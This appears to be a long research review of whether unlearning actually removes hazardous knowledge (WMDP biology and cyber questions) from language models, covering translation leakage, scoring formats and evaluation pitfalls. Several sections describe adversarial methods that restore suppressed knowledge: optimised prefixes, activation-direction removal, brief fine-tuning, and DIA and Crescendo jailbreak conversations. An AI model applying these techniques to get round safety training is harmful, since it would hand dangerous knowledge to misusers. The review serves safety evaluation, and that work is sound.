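Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of invented facts about authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. They then trained it, in one of the five languages, to say it did not know the answers to questions about two of those authors. A second model judged whether each reply meant the same as the right answer, giving a score out of 100. Before unlearning, the models scored 82 to 99 in the language they had learned the facts in but only 4 to 16 in the others. Few answers could therefore return in another language, and the study is more informative about how far unlearning in one language weakens facts learned in another.

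Unlearning in English sometimes greatly weakened what a model had been taught in another language. A model taught in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points, and one taught in German lost 41 of 90. A model taught in Russian lost only 10 of 95, and one taught in Chinese lost nothing on average. Xiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared scripts and language families. Turkish shares a script with English but not a language family, while Russian shares the family but not the script, so script seems to matter more on these figures, which fits the Hindi result.

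In the Turkish case, unlearning in English damaged the model's Turkish answers even though it had scored only 11 when asked about the same facts in English. Another experiment, in which a model taught in English was asked questions in German, suggests why. Telling that model to reply in English raised its score by 61 points, so it could evidently recall the facts when asked in German but had failed to put the answers into German.

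Xiang and colleagues also compared activations before and after unlearning. The similarity between languages changed little in the early and middle layers, and most of the change came in the late layers. They estimated the direction of that change from questions about other authors and subtracted it while the model was running. This restored about half of the lost score on Qwen and 90% on Gemma2-9B, and a direction taken from English questions also helped in the other languages. These figures are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the same facts they tested. Subtracting the direction alters the model's activations, so this is not a re-test, but the recovery does mean that much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

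Other studies taught a model the facts in every language and then made it forget them in one. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, did this with Aya-Expanse-8B in ten languages and found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language of unlearning, with some spread between pairs such as English and French. Three methods gave similar patterns, and similarity in syntax predicted the spread best. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because there was little forgetting in English that could spread. After gradient ascent in English, one model's scores on the facts to forget fell only to between 0.87 and 0.92 in English and stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian.

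Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, got nearly the opposite result with real facts about events after Llama-3.1's release. They taught the 8B model these facts in ten languages, then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the right answer. Before unlearning, the taught model scored 0.77, while a model never taught the facts scored 0.21. After unlearning with SimNPO, the score was 0.15 in the language used for unlearning and 0.16 in the other nine.

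Shao and colleagues call the spread incomplete because the other languages scored higher than the language of unlearning under every method. By Skow and colleagues' standard it was complete, at least on average, since all six methods left scores in the other languages below those of the model that had never learned the facts. Unlearning also damaged knowledge and skills that the model should have kept. The researchers had paired each topic with a similar one that the model should keep, such as Hurricane Milton for Hurricane Helene. In the other nine languages, overlap on those neighbouring facts fell from 0.76 to 0.43 under the gentlest method. Accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 81% to between 53% and 72%.

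Much of the disagreement probably comes from how far each team pushed the unlearning. Skow and colleagues stopped soon after the model had lost the facts in one language, and it kept most of its access to them in other languages. Shao and colleagues went past that point, and both the forgetting and the damage spread to the other languages. They also failed to make a model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the other nine, where overlap fell from 0.81 to 0.18 or less. The effect was stronger from English to Bengali than the reverse, as GradDiff in English left an overlap of 0.01 in Bengali, while GradDiff in Bengali left 0.52 in English.

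Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, counted leaks fact by fact. They took the facts that an unlearned model failed to give in one language, measured what share of them it still gave in each of the others, and averaged those shares into a *knowledge persistence score*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B 3,800 facts about invented people in eight languages, applied unlearning in all eight, and also tested the model in Spanish and Afrikaans. The table shows the results for NPO.

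| Facts to forget | Failed in English, given in the other seven | Failed in English, given in Spanish or Afrikaans | Average over all eight starting languages, given in the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| 3% | 17% | 5% | 37% |
| 5% | 17% | 5% | 31% |

So unlearning left gaps even when it was done in every language the model had learned from, and the gaps grew when there was more to forget. The 1% row is based on only 38 facts. The score also has no comparison model, so a lucky guess at someone's nationality counts as persistence. It also counts a fact as forgotten in Tamil even if the model could never give it in Tamil, which may partly explain why the scores are higher for most starting languages than for English.

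### From invented authors to hazard questions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns invented people or recent events that researchers taught to fairly small models shortly before making them forget. Hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the same fact may appear in many documents and several languages. That could link the languages more closely, so that forgetting in one spreads more to the others, or it could let the model recall the fact separately in each language. The questions also differ, because a question about an invented author contains the author's name, which Hwang and colleagues left untranslated, whereas a hazard question depends on technical terms that often change between languages.

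Farashah and colleagues ran a test closer to the hazard case. They tried to remove national stereotypes that a model had learned in pretraining, and removing one in English did not always remove it in Hindi. But a stereotype is a tendency to pick a certain answer, so it may behave differently from expert knowledge.

Results for translated hazard questions are mixed. Translation recovered some of the knowledge for Llama with LLMU in Doshi and Stickland's study, but none for ELM in Jang and colleagues' study. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested a system of refusal rules on the WMDP questions in English and translated only the questions about invented authors. A rival filter caught every forbidden question about those authors in English, but only 11% to 20% in Russian. Refusals that a model learns in training can also fail in other languages.

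The recovered share in a translated re-test of hazard questions should be calculated from the original model's score in that language, not its English score. Suppose the original model scores 66% in English and 45% in Bengali, and the unlearned model scores 37% in Bengali. The recovered share is then (37 − 25) / (45 − 25), or 60%. Using the English score would give 29%.

Re-testing a model in another language is uninformative if the model can't understand that language. On the four-option reading questions that Skow and colleagues used to check their models, Llama-3.2-3B scored 83.6% in English, 70.1% in Russian and 25.2% in Somali. The Somali score is about what guessing would get, so a score of 25% on hazard questions in Somali would not be evidence that the model had forgotten anything.

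Letting the model reply in English helps only when its difficulty is in writing the answer. It helped greatly in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of ordinary models on facts about Nigeria, it changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.9 points for questions in Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. *NaijaFacts* concludes that the models do not know those facts, but the result would be the same if they had misunderstood the questions. In Shao and colleagues' study, the models had learned the facts in all ten languages, and forcing them to reply in a different language made them reveal less.

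Scores can also go up in translation without any unlearning. According to *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, models can do better on a question in its original language than in English, even though their English is generally stronger. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), when GPT-4o got a physics question wrong on all three attempts in English, it got the translated versions right 18% of the time. Many of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. A tester who takes the questions an unlearned model fails in English and asks them in Hindi should therefore expect some correct answers even if the knowledge is gone. The tester should also run the original model through the same procedure for comparison.

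Translation can change a question. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" becoming "where", to which a country would also be a correct answer. They had one model translate each question back into English without seeing the original, and compared the two versions. A second model then reviewed every translation, and people checked 20 samples of 100. Skow and colleagues relied on automatic checks. In 19 languages, more than half of their question pairs failed at the back-translation step. Their results for the rarest languages are therefore the least certain, but this hardly affects the finding about Russian.

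Translation can also cause scoring errors on multiple-choice tests. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), which translated a 30-question physics test into many languages, found that translations into other scripts sometimes replaced the option letters with local characters. Letter scoring looks only for A, B, C and D, so a translated hazard test with this fault could give a low score to a model that knows the answers.

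## Does it matter whether the model picks an answer or writes one?

Almost all the hazard-question scores so far come from multiple-choice tests, but someone trying to misuse a model would want it to write an answer. In the Harry Potter tests, the altered model revealed little when it continued a story but scored almost as well as before on a quiz. On hazard questions, too, unlearned models often do worse when they have to write an answer than when they pick one. Much of that gap comes from models writing nonsense or declining to answer, neither of which means they don't know the answer.

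### Picking, rating and writing

A model that picks a letter only has to recognise the right answer among four and match it to its label. A tester can also leave the options out of the prompt, so that the model can't compare them, and measure the probability it assigns to the text of each one. Writing an answer is usually hardest, because the model has to recall the answer and put it into readable words.

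Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give formulas for the first two formats. Letter scoring takes the letter with the highest

*P*(letter | question with its options).

*Text scoring* takes the option with the highest

(1/*n*) × log *P*(text of the option | question without options),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the option's text. Each extra token makes a text less probable, so without the division by *n* long options would usually lose.

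The two rules can give different results for the same model. The table shows this with invented probabilities for the earlier question about which organelle produces most of a cell's ATP.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of each token of the text | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ribosome | 0.10 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| B. Mitochondrion | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| C. Golgi apparatus | 0.15 | 0.05, then 0.98 | −1.51 |
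| D. Lysosome | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Letter scoring gives B, which is right. Text scoring gives C, because "apparatus" is almost certain to follow "Golgi" and raises the average, even though the whole phrase is only a quarter as probable as "Mitochondrion". Suppose the model also gives a probability of 0.50 to a meaningless symbol as the first token of its reply. If it always writes the most probable token, it will write the symbol, and a grader will find no answer.

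Missing answers of this kind explain most of the difference in accuracy between picking a letter and writing one for RMU on Zephyr-7B. When the model's most probable next token was a valid letter, Jang and colleagues measured 38.9% accuracy by letter scoring and 38.7% from the written replies.

### One prefix, two scores

Feng and colleagues put an optimised prefix, a string that an automated search had found, before the biology questions and tested a model unlearned with RMU. Letter scoring gave 53.9%, close to the original model's accuracy. When they checked the answers the model wrote, accuracy was 26.3%. They concluded that the prefix may raise multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the knowledge is really there. (The search may also put information into the prefix, which is a separate problem.)

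The 26.3% is hard to interpret by itself because guessing scores 25% if the prompt lists the options and close to zero if it doesn't. But Feng and colleagues describe the result as little improvement, so the prefix can't have restored much knowledge that the model could express in writing.

Another experiment compared RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, using 100 questions each from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each question, it searched for the shortest string that made the model give the right answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough. It used three definitions of a right answer.

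| What counted as right | RMU, compared with the original model | NPO, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | Fewer on biology and cybersecurity | More |

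In the last row, NPO looks worse than no unlearning. This is odd because models unlearned with NPO give mostly incoherent answers to hazard questions without an added string. Perhaps NPO makes a model easier to push towards any given text, true or false. If so, the extra successes are not evidence of extra knowledge.

The two scoring methods also gave different results after Feng and colleagues trained the unlearned models a little more. Accuracy tended to return to its original level under letter scoring but recovered less under text scoring, particularly for NPO.

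They recommend that researchers publish a *cross-format leakage matrix*, a table showing how much of the material each model was meant to forget it still produces in each format. In their view, a model that can still produce the material in any format has not truly unlearned it. The table would be easier to read if each column also gave the original model's score and the score for guessing, which is 25% when the model picks a letter and almost zero when it writes an answer without seeing options.

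### Taking the options away

Some WMDP questions can't be answered without their options. A harmless example would be "Which of these cells contains the most mitochondria?" In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to look for such questions among the 1,273 on biology. They dropped 197, leaving 1,076.

O'Brien and colleagues used text scoring for these questions, though, instead of letting the models write answers. They ran the model once for each of the four options and took the one with the highest average log-probability. This needs no grader, and guessing still gives 25%, but the test can't show whether the model would ever produce the answer by itself.

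O'Brien and colleagues also looked for questions that a model can answer without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three large models given only the answer options scored between 50.1% and 54.7%. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if all three had guessed at random. Removing those 405 questions left 868. An ordinary model that the team had trained scored 73.3% on the removed questions and 43.2% on the rest.

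The smaller set is probably fairer, but it may leave out some questions that do test knowledge, because a model with knowledge of biology can sometimes identify three of the options as false statements without the question.

These shortcuts change what a score of 25% means. A test-taker who knows no biology can use them to get 46%. Even a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on text without most of the hazardous biology got 39.9% on the full set. An unlearned model that scores 27% is therefore doing worse than ignorance alone would predict. This suggests that unlearning disrupts how the model handles these questions, whether or not it also removes the facts.

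A re-test can therefore also raise the score by restoring test-taking skill alone. Doshi and Stickland's best result on hazardous biology was 43.2% after crediting missing answers, which is below what the longest-option rule achieves, so some of that gain may not reflect knowledge of biology. The 57.3% that ELM reached on Zephyr with Hindi filler is stronger evidence of such knowledge, because it is higher than any of the three large models scored without the questions, and Zephyr is much smaller than they are.

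The format also affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, the approach behind RR. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering lowered them slightly more on questions without options, where the filtered models scored at chance.

### What unlearned models write

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had the resulting models write answers to hazardous biology questions. A separate model judged whether each reply implied the reference answer, and the *entailment score* is the share of replies that did. They put two examples of short answers before each question so that bad formatting would not be mistaken for forgetting. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade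 the replies.

Two of the methods teach the model to decline. IDK+AP trains it to answer hazardous questions with a phrase such as "I don't know" and to keep answering other questions normally. DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

| Method | Entailment score | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 62% |
| ELM | 38% | 31% |
| DPO | 24% | 25% |
| RMU+LAT | 21% | 17% |
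| RR | 18% | 15% |
| RMU | 16% | 12% |
| IDK+AP | 7% | 8% |
| GradDiff | 3% | 1% |
| NPO | 2% | 1% |
| SimNPO | 0% | 0% |
| TAR | 0% | 0% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the question format and little on the choice of grader. The NPO and RMU models are almost tied on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%, but when they have to write an answer, the RMU model is right eight times as often as the NPO model.

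NPO's low score is mostly a sign of damage to the model. On one question, the NPO model just repeated a meaningless fragment. Fan and colleagues found that it gave all four option letters similarly low scores, while its top-ranked tokens were malformed text. It scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for RMU, and did far worse than RMU on tests of following instructions and solving math word problems. *RA²* (2026), which proposes a method for protecting knowledge close to the forgotten material, found the same problem with plain gradient ascent and GradDiff. Both produced degenerate text throughout a general-knowledge test.

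RMU's writing problems depend more on the topic. *RA²* reports that on one set of general questions, RMU's answers and the new method's both overlapped about 49% with the original model's. With hazard material in front of the questions, the overlap fell to 28% for RMU and 44% for the new method.

Fan and colleagues' "open question answering" test may have listed the answer options. In their printed example, the original model's reply starts with the letter of the right option and repeats its text, so that prompt apparently included them. The original model also scored 70% on this test, close to its 71.0% on multiple choice in Doshi and Stickland's study. If the options were listed, guessing would score about 25%, and RMU's 16% would mean that it often failed to choose any option.

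Reading the replies can also show whether a model's reasoning supports the correct letter it picks. In an informal experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the model's activations raised multiple-choice scores by about 25 points for both RMU and a variant of RMU. In a small sample of newly correct questions, the reasoning supported the right option in only 40% of replies for RMU and 47% for the variant. The other replies contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or gave no support for it.

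Even on questions the models answered correctly throughout, only 60% to 63% of the replies were sound. The recovered answers were worse than that, but not by as much as the 40% alone suggests. A sound reply also doesn't prove that a model knew the answer, since a model can sometimes write a plausible justification for a lucky guess.

### The same fact in four forms

Unlearning does not always affect written answers most, because the effect depends on what the training targeted. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make models forget 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell in four formats: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question and a question to be answered one character at a time. In the table, *rejection tuning* means training the model on questions paired with refusals.

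| Method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | −58% | −34% | −6% | −19% |
| DPO | −49% | −27% | −4% | −12% |
| Gradient ascent | −42% | −49% | −20% | −15% |
| NPO | −47% | −53% | −20% | −17% |

Rejection tuning looks like the best method on plain questions but has almost no effect on multiple choice. Part of this gap arises because a model that has forgotten everything still gives the right option a probability of about 25%, so the original 71.5% could only fall by about 65% in relative terms. After correcting for this, rejection tuning removed 9% of the original model's advantage over guessing and gradient ascent removed 31%, which is still far less forgetting than on the plain questions.

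Ye and colleagues give two explanations. Rejection tuning and DPO train on questions and answers, so the refusal becomes tied to that format. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text and make particular tokens less probable. A model trained this way may be unlikely to write "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth, but it can still pick "A" if 1947 is option A, because the training didn't make "A" less probable.

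The character-by-character test supports the second explanation on Llama. The model has to give the same facts as in the plain questions but write them in different tokens, and gradient ascent had only about a third of its usual effect. The results on a second model, Mistral-7B, are less clear. NPO cut the probability of answers spelled out character by character by 80%, but the probability also fell by 72% for facts the model should have kept, so most of the drop was general damage.

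NPO leaves multiple-choice answers mostly intact in Ye and colleagues' tests but brings accuracy on hazard questions close to chance. One likely reason is that researchers normally judge unlearning on WMDP by multiple-choice accuracy, so they choose settings that lower it. Ye and colleagues' models had also forgotten much less, since even on plain questions the probability of the right answer fell by only about half.

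*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* compares question formats using harmless claims from scientific papers. It splits the questions about each claim into two sets, applies unlearning to one and tests the model on both. On computer science claims, the unlearning method GradDiff reduced OLMo-3-7B's rate of exact answers from 94% to 58% on the set used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set.

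In the set used for unlearning, the same model then got 15% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, 39% of the fill-in-the-blank ones and 67% of the true-or-false ones. It made no errors on the true-or-false questions in the other set. A model that had simply lost the claims would get about half of the true-or-false questions wrong, so the 67% error rate suggests that the model still recognised many of the statements and had learned to give the opposite answer. The paper instead treats that figure as a sign of the strongest forgetting.

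A small test with 50 open-ended questions gave a more encouraging result. The average negative log-probability of the right answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59, so the model assigned them lower probabilities even though the unlearning had used only closed formats. The test did not check what the model would write.

### Offering "I don't know"

A standard multiple-choice test forces a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Adding a fifth option, such as "I don't know", should in principle distinguish a model that doesn't know from one that guessed wrong. *Leak@k* (2025) added such an option to the biology questions and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option. The original model chose the fifth option 12.4% of the time, RMU 62.5% and NPO 94.2%.

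*Leak@k* interprets the NPO result as effective removal, while noting that the model often writes gibberish. The 94.2% may have a simpler cause. NPO trains a model to assign low probability to hazardous text, and a polite apology contains none, so any bland sentence might have produced a similar result.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of explanation with letter choices. The researchers added "I don't know" as option E, then replaced it with "I like the weather in California". Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods, including NPO, chose E at similarly high rates in both versions. When the researchers shuffled the position of the extra option, NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice among five options. These models had been avoiding A to D, and their choice of E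 did not depend on its wording.

RMU chose "I don't know" only 8.8% of the time in Gu and colleagues' test, compared with 62.5% in *Leak@k*. The two teams may have used different copies of the model, but the gap is so large that the scoring rule probably explains much of it. A fifth option is therefore informative only if the test also includes an irrelevant control and shuffles the positions.

Gu and colleagues also counted refusals in written answers. A model trained with RMU alone declined only 1.4% of the hazard questions and often made up an answer. After extra training to answer "I don't know", it declined 63.4%, but when they asked the questions again, it declined only 26.2% both times. A model that stops refusing hasn't necessarily recovered the knowledge, because its second answer may be wrong.

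### Which format reveals more

Multiple-choice questions reveal more of what a model knows than open-ended ones if the model has learned to decline. IDK+AP is the clearest case on hazard questions. In Fan and colleagues' test, a model trained with this method wrote the right answer only 7% of the time. Gu and colleagues found that such a model often refused to write an answer but kept high multiple-choice accuracy on the same questions. Ye and colleagues' results for rejection tuning suggest the same.

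After NPO, SimNPO or GradDiff, the model shows little surviving knowledge in either format, and its written answers mainly show that it can no longer write properly. After RMU, the written answers are slightly better but still mostly wrong or unusable, and the prefix that restored the model's multiple-choice answers did little to improve its written ones.

ELM may be an exception. Applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 32.5% when picking letters in Jang and colleagues' study, about 16% of the original model's advantage over guessing. It scored 38% in Fan and colleagues' written test. That is 29% of the original's advantage over guessing if the prompt listed the options, or 54% of the original's score if it didn't. But the teams trained their own copies, and the two sample answers in the written test may have helped, since Diamant and colleagues found that ELM improves when a prompt contains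 solved examples.

Writing the right answer without seeing any options is better evidence that a model knows it than picking the right letter, because luck and shortcuts help much less. However, a grader who checks only for the answer can't tell forgetting from a refusal or gibberish, so failing to write the answer is weaker evidence of ignorance than picking a wrong letter.

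## Do adversarial prompts bring the answers back?

In the 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP questions, Li and colleagues also tried and failed to jailbreak their own unlearned model. They slightly changed one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt so that Yi-34B, a larger chat model than Zephyr, refused to answer. Then they ran GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for a string that makes a model begin its reply in a chosen way. GCG jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor.

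This was an early version of RMU, then called CUT, which pushed activations towards those of a novice instead of in a random direction. Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative and took the result as a sign of resilience. But the experiment used only two prompts, and a search designed to overcome refusals may not suit a model that breaks down instead of refusing.

### An attack fitted to unlearning

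Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) overturned that result in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, one they unlearned themselves with NPO, and one they trained with DPO to refuse questions on the same topics. They had full access to each model's internals and to the original model, far more than a chatbot user has. All scores come from letter scoring.

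Before attacking the RMU model, Łucki and colleagues chatted with it, and this suggested why GCG had failed. Single words can disrupt the model's output, whatever the intent of the question. Asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then wrote "sananitizer", and ended in repeated fragments. In one hazard question, the disruption started at the first syllable of "virulence" and affected every token after it. Even when the researchers supplied the opening of a correct reply, the model couldn't continue it sensibly. GCG only tries to make a model start its reply in the right way, which doesn't help if the model can't continue from there.

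In their own search, they looked for a prefix that would stop the model from reacting to the question as hazardous. They fitted it to six questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong, then put it in front of every question in the biology test. Those six questions are less than half a percent of the test, so getting them right could not by itself explain a large rise in the score. The table shows the results next to those of other techniques that read or change the model's internals. The original model scored 64.4%.

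| Test on the biology questions | Alters the model? | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | No | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised prefix | No | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Answer letter read from the best layer | No | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| One direction per layer removed from the activations | While it runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Small share of the weights removed | Yes | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
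| Further training on five hazardous texts | Yes | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

With the prefix, the recovered share was 73% for RMU, 53% for NPO and 61% for the refusal-trained model, compared with 12%, 11% and 7% on the standard test. The refusal-trained model fell between the two unlearned models instead of recovering far more than either. Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats that conclusion.

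The refusal-trained model is unusual, though. It was trained on four-option questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from hazardous papers, with a refusal as the preferred reply and the right option as the rejected one. This directly trained the model not to give the correct letter, which ordinary refusal training doesn't need to do. The training also affected performance well beyond its target. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 49.7%, and it got only 28.6% on the chemistry questions, compared with the 45.8% that Li and colleagues measured for the original Zephyr.

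NPO held up best against most of these techniques, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. It lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. On cybersecurity, where the original model scored 42.6%, the prefix raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 35.3%, NPO's from 32.7% to 37.0% and the refusal-trained model's from 33.5% to 36.7%. Łucki and colleagues treat the cybersecurity results as volatile because these differences are small.

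### What the model still held

The best prefix still missed about a quarter of the knowledge left in the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues also compared the activations of the original and altered models on hazardous questions, found the average difference at each layer, and removed that direction from the altered model's activations as it ran. RMU's accuracy returned to 64.7%, slightly above the original's. One direction per layer can't hold the answers to hundreds of different questions, so those answers must have come from the RMU model's own weights. This method interferes with the model's processing, so it isn't a re-test, but it shows how much a re-test could have found.

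The same technique raised RMU's score to between 52.5% and 54.6% without using the original model. Reading the answer letter from intermediate layers, by contrast, recovered almost nothing from RMU, much like the probes that Jang and colleagues trained. Someone who used only this second method would have concluded that RMU had lost the knowledge, even though it could score 64.7% after a small correction.

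A little further training had a similar effect. Training on ten examples from biology material that excludes the hazardous topics raised RMU's score to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model's to 57.0% and NPO's to 52.7%, while lowering MMLU scores by less than two points. A thousand examples fully restored all three models' scores. For NPO and the refusal-trained model, the examples were multiple-choice questions with answers, so part of the gain may come from relearning to answer with a letter. RMU's recovery is harder to explain that way because its examples were plain text.

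Łucki and colleagues also tried changing the questions. Paraphrases, translations into less common languages and added examples barely raised RMU's score, in line with Jang and colleagues' results. Inserting odd characters at regular intervals did not raise it either. But when they disturbed the spelling only at the points where RMU was reacting, its score came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. The gap may have narrowed partly because the original model did worse on garbled text. NPO and the refusal-trained model also scored higher on these questions, although Łucki and colleagues had fitted the changes to RMU.

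That experiment is useful partly because it included the original model. The prefix experiment left it out, so we can't tell whether the prefix itself reduced accuracy.

Adversarial prefixes can restore a model's fluency without making its answers correct. Łucki and colleagues found it easy to make prefixes that got RMU to converse fluently again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. Among 24 prefixes, those that produced the most natural text were not always the most accurate. Counting every cooperative reply as a successful jailbreak would therefore overstate what the model reveals. Some prefixes with high letter scores did not restore readable writing, so a grader who dismisses the model's gibberish could understate what it reveals. This pattern fits Feng and colleagues' result, in which a score of 53.9% by letter scoring fell to 26.3% in written answers.

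Even ordinary formatting made a large difference. One early version of the refusal-trained model scored 28.7% on questions sent as chat messages and 46.8% on questions sent as plain text, while the original model scored about 64% either way. Łucki and colleagues then closed the gap by mixing both formats in training, but a tester who had used only the chat format would have missed most of the knowledge left in that early version.

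### Five methods under three attacks

Diamant and colleagues made attacks a standard part of their benchmark, WMDP++, which extends the WMDP tests. They attacked Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with material the model should keep.

One of the three attacks was an optimised prefix made with Łucki and colleagues' software. The other two need no access to the model's internals. DIA (Dialogue Injection Attack) precedes the question with an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to cooperate. Crescendo approaches the subject gradually over several turns. All three ended with the usual multiple-choice question, scored by answer letter. A further attack was left out because its prompts tended to give away the answers.

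| Biology questions | Standard | Optimised prefix | DIA | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
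| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

The standard test is a poor guide to how much an attack will recover. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO scored about the same on the standard test, at 25.0% and 26.1%. Under attack, SimNPO reached 60.1%, a recovered share of 80%, while RMU reached 28.1%, a share of 7%. OrthoGrad recovered even more than SimNPO. The results for cybersecurity were similar, but the gains were smaller. On Llama, SimNPO rose from 27.6% to 38.7% and OrthoGrad from 27.6% to 40.0%, compared with 44.4% for the original model, and RMU did not change.

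RMU's result on Llama is less impressive than it looks, because this version of RMU also lowered MMLU from 60.1% to 40.2% and damaged safe knowledge close to the hazardous topics. The cybersecurity version scored 23.0% on MMLU, so it could no longer do multiple-choice tests on any subject. A prefix might fail on such a model because the hazardous knowledge is gone, or because the model is too damaged to use whatever knowledge it still has.

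Conversational attacks recovered almost nothing except from ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo beat the optimised prefix. Diamant and colleagues infer that these models are relatively safe as long as attackers lack full access. But some of the low scores are suspicious because they are identical. SimNPO on Llama scored 24.67% (314 of 1,273 questions) under both conversational attacks, and the same figure appears repeatedly in their tests with solved examples. Most likely, the model chose the same letter every time, and that letter is the correct answer to 314 questions. If so, the long conversation left the model unable to respond to the question, and the score doesn't measure its knowledge.

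DIA and Crescendo are also an odd choice for this test, because they are designed to stop a model from refusing, and an unlearned model usually doesn't refuse. Prompts that need no access to a model's internals can do much better. Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler recovered more from ELM, on both Llama and Zephyr, than any of Diamant and colleagues' three attacks.

### The same model at 53.9% and 36.4%

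The Zephyr results for RMU are hard to reconcile. Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues both say they used the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, and their standard scores are close, at 29.9% and 31.7%. But with the same kind of optimised prefix, the scores rose to 53.9% and 36.4% respectively.

Chance in the search could explain much of the gap. Łucki and colleagues had 24 prefixes for RMU, which differed widely in accuracy, and presumably reported the best one, whereas Diamant and colleagues describe a single two-stage search. Formatting could matter just as much, since accuracy with one of Łucki and colleagues' prefixes was 51.4% with chat formatting and 31.2% without it, a larger gap than the one between the two studies. Diamant and colleagues' search also favoured readable text, a requirement that Łucki and colleagues dropped.

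However, their search did better against NPO on Zephyr, getting 51.7% compared with 46.0% in the earlier study, although the two NPO models came from different teams. This suggests that the cause has something to do with RMU in particular, rather than a weaker search in general. Łucki and colleagues had adapted their search to the way RMU disrupts a model, whereas Diamant and colleagues describe one configuration for all five methods. Settling the matter would require running both searches on the same model with the same formatting.

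For now, 53.9% is the better estimate of what a prefix can recover from this model, because one search failing to find an effective prefix doesn't invalidate another search that found one. Using 53.9% instead of 36.4% would move RMU from the most robust of the five methods on Zephyr to almost level with ELM as the least robust.

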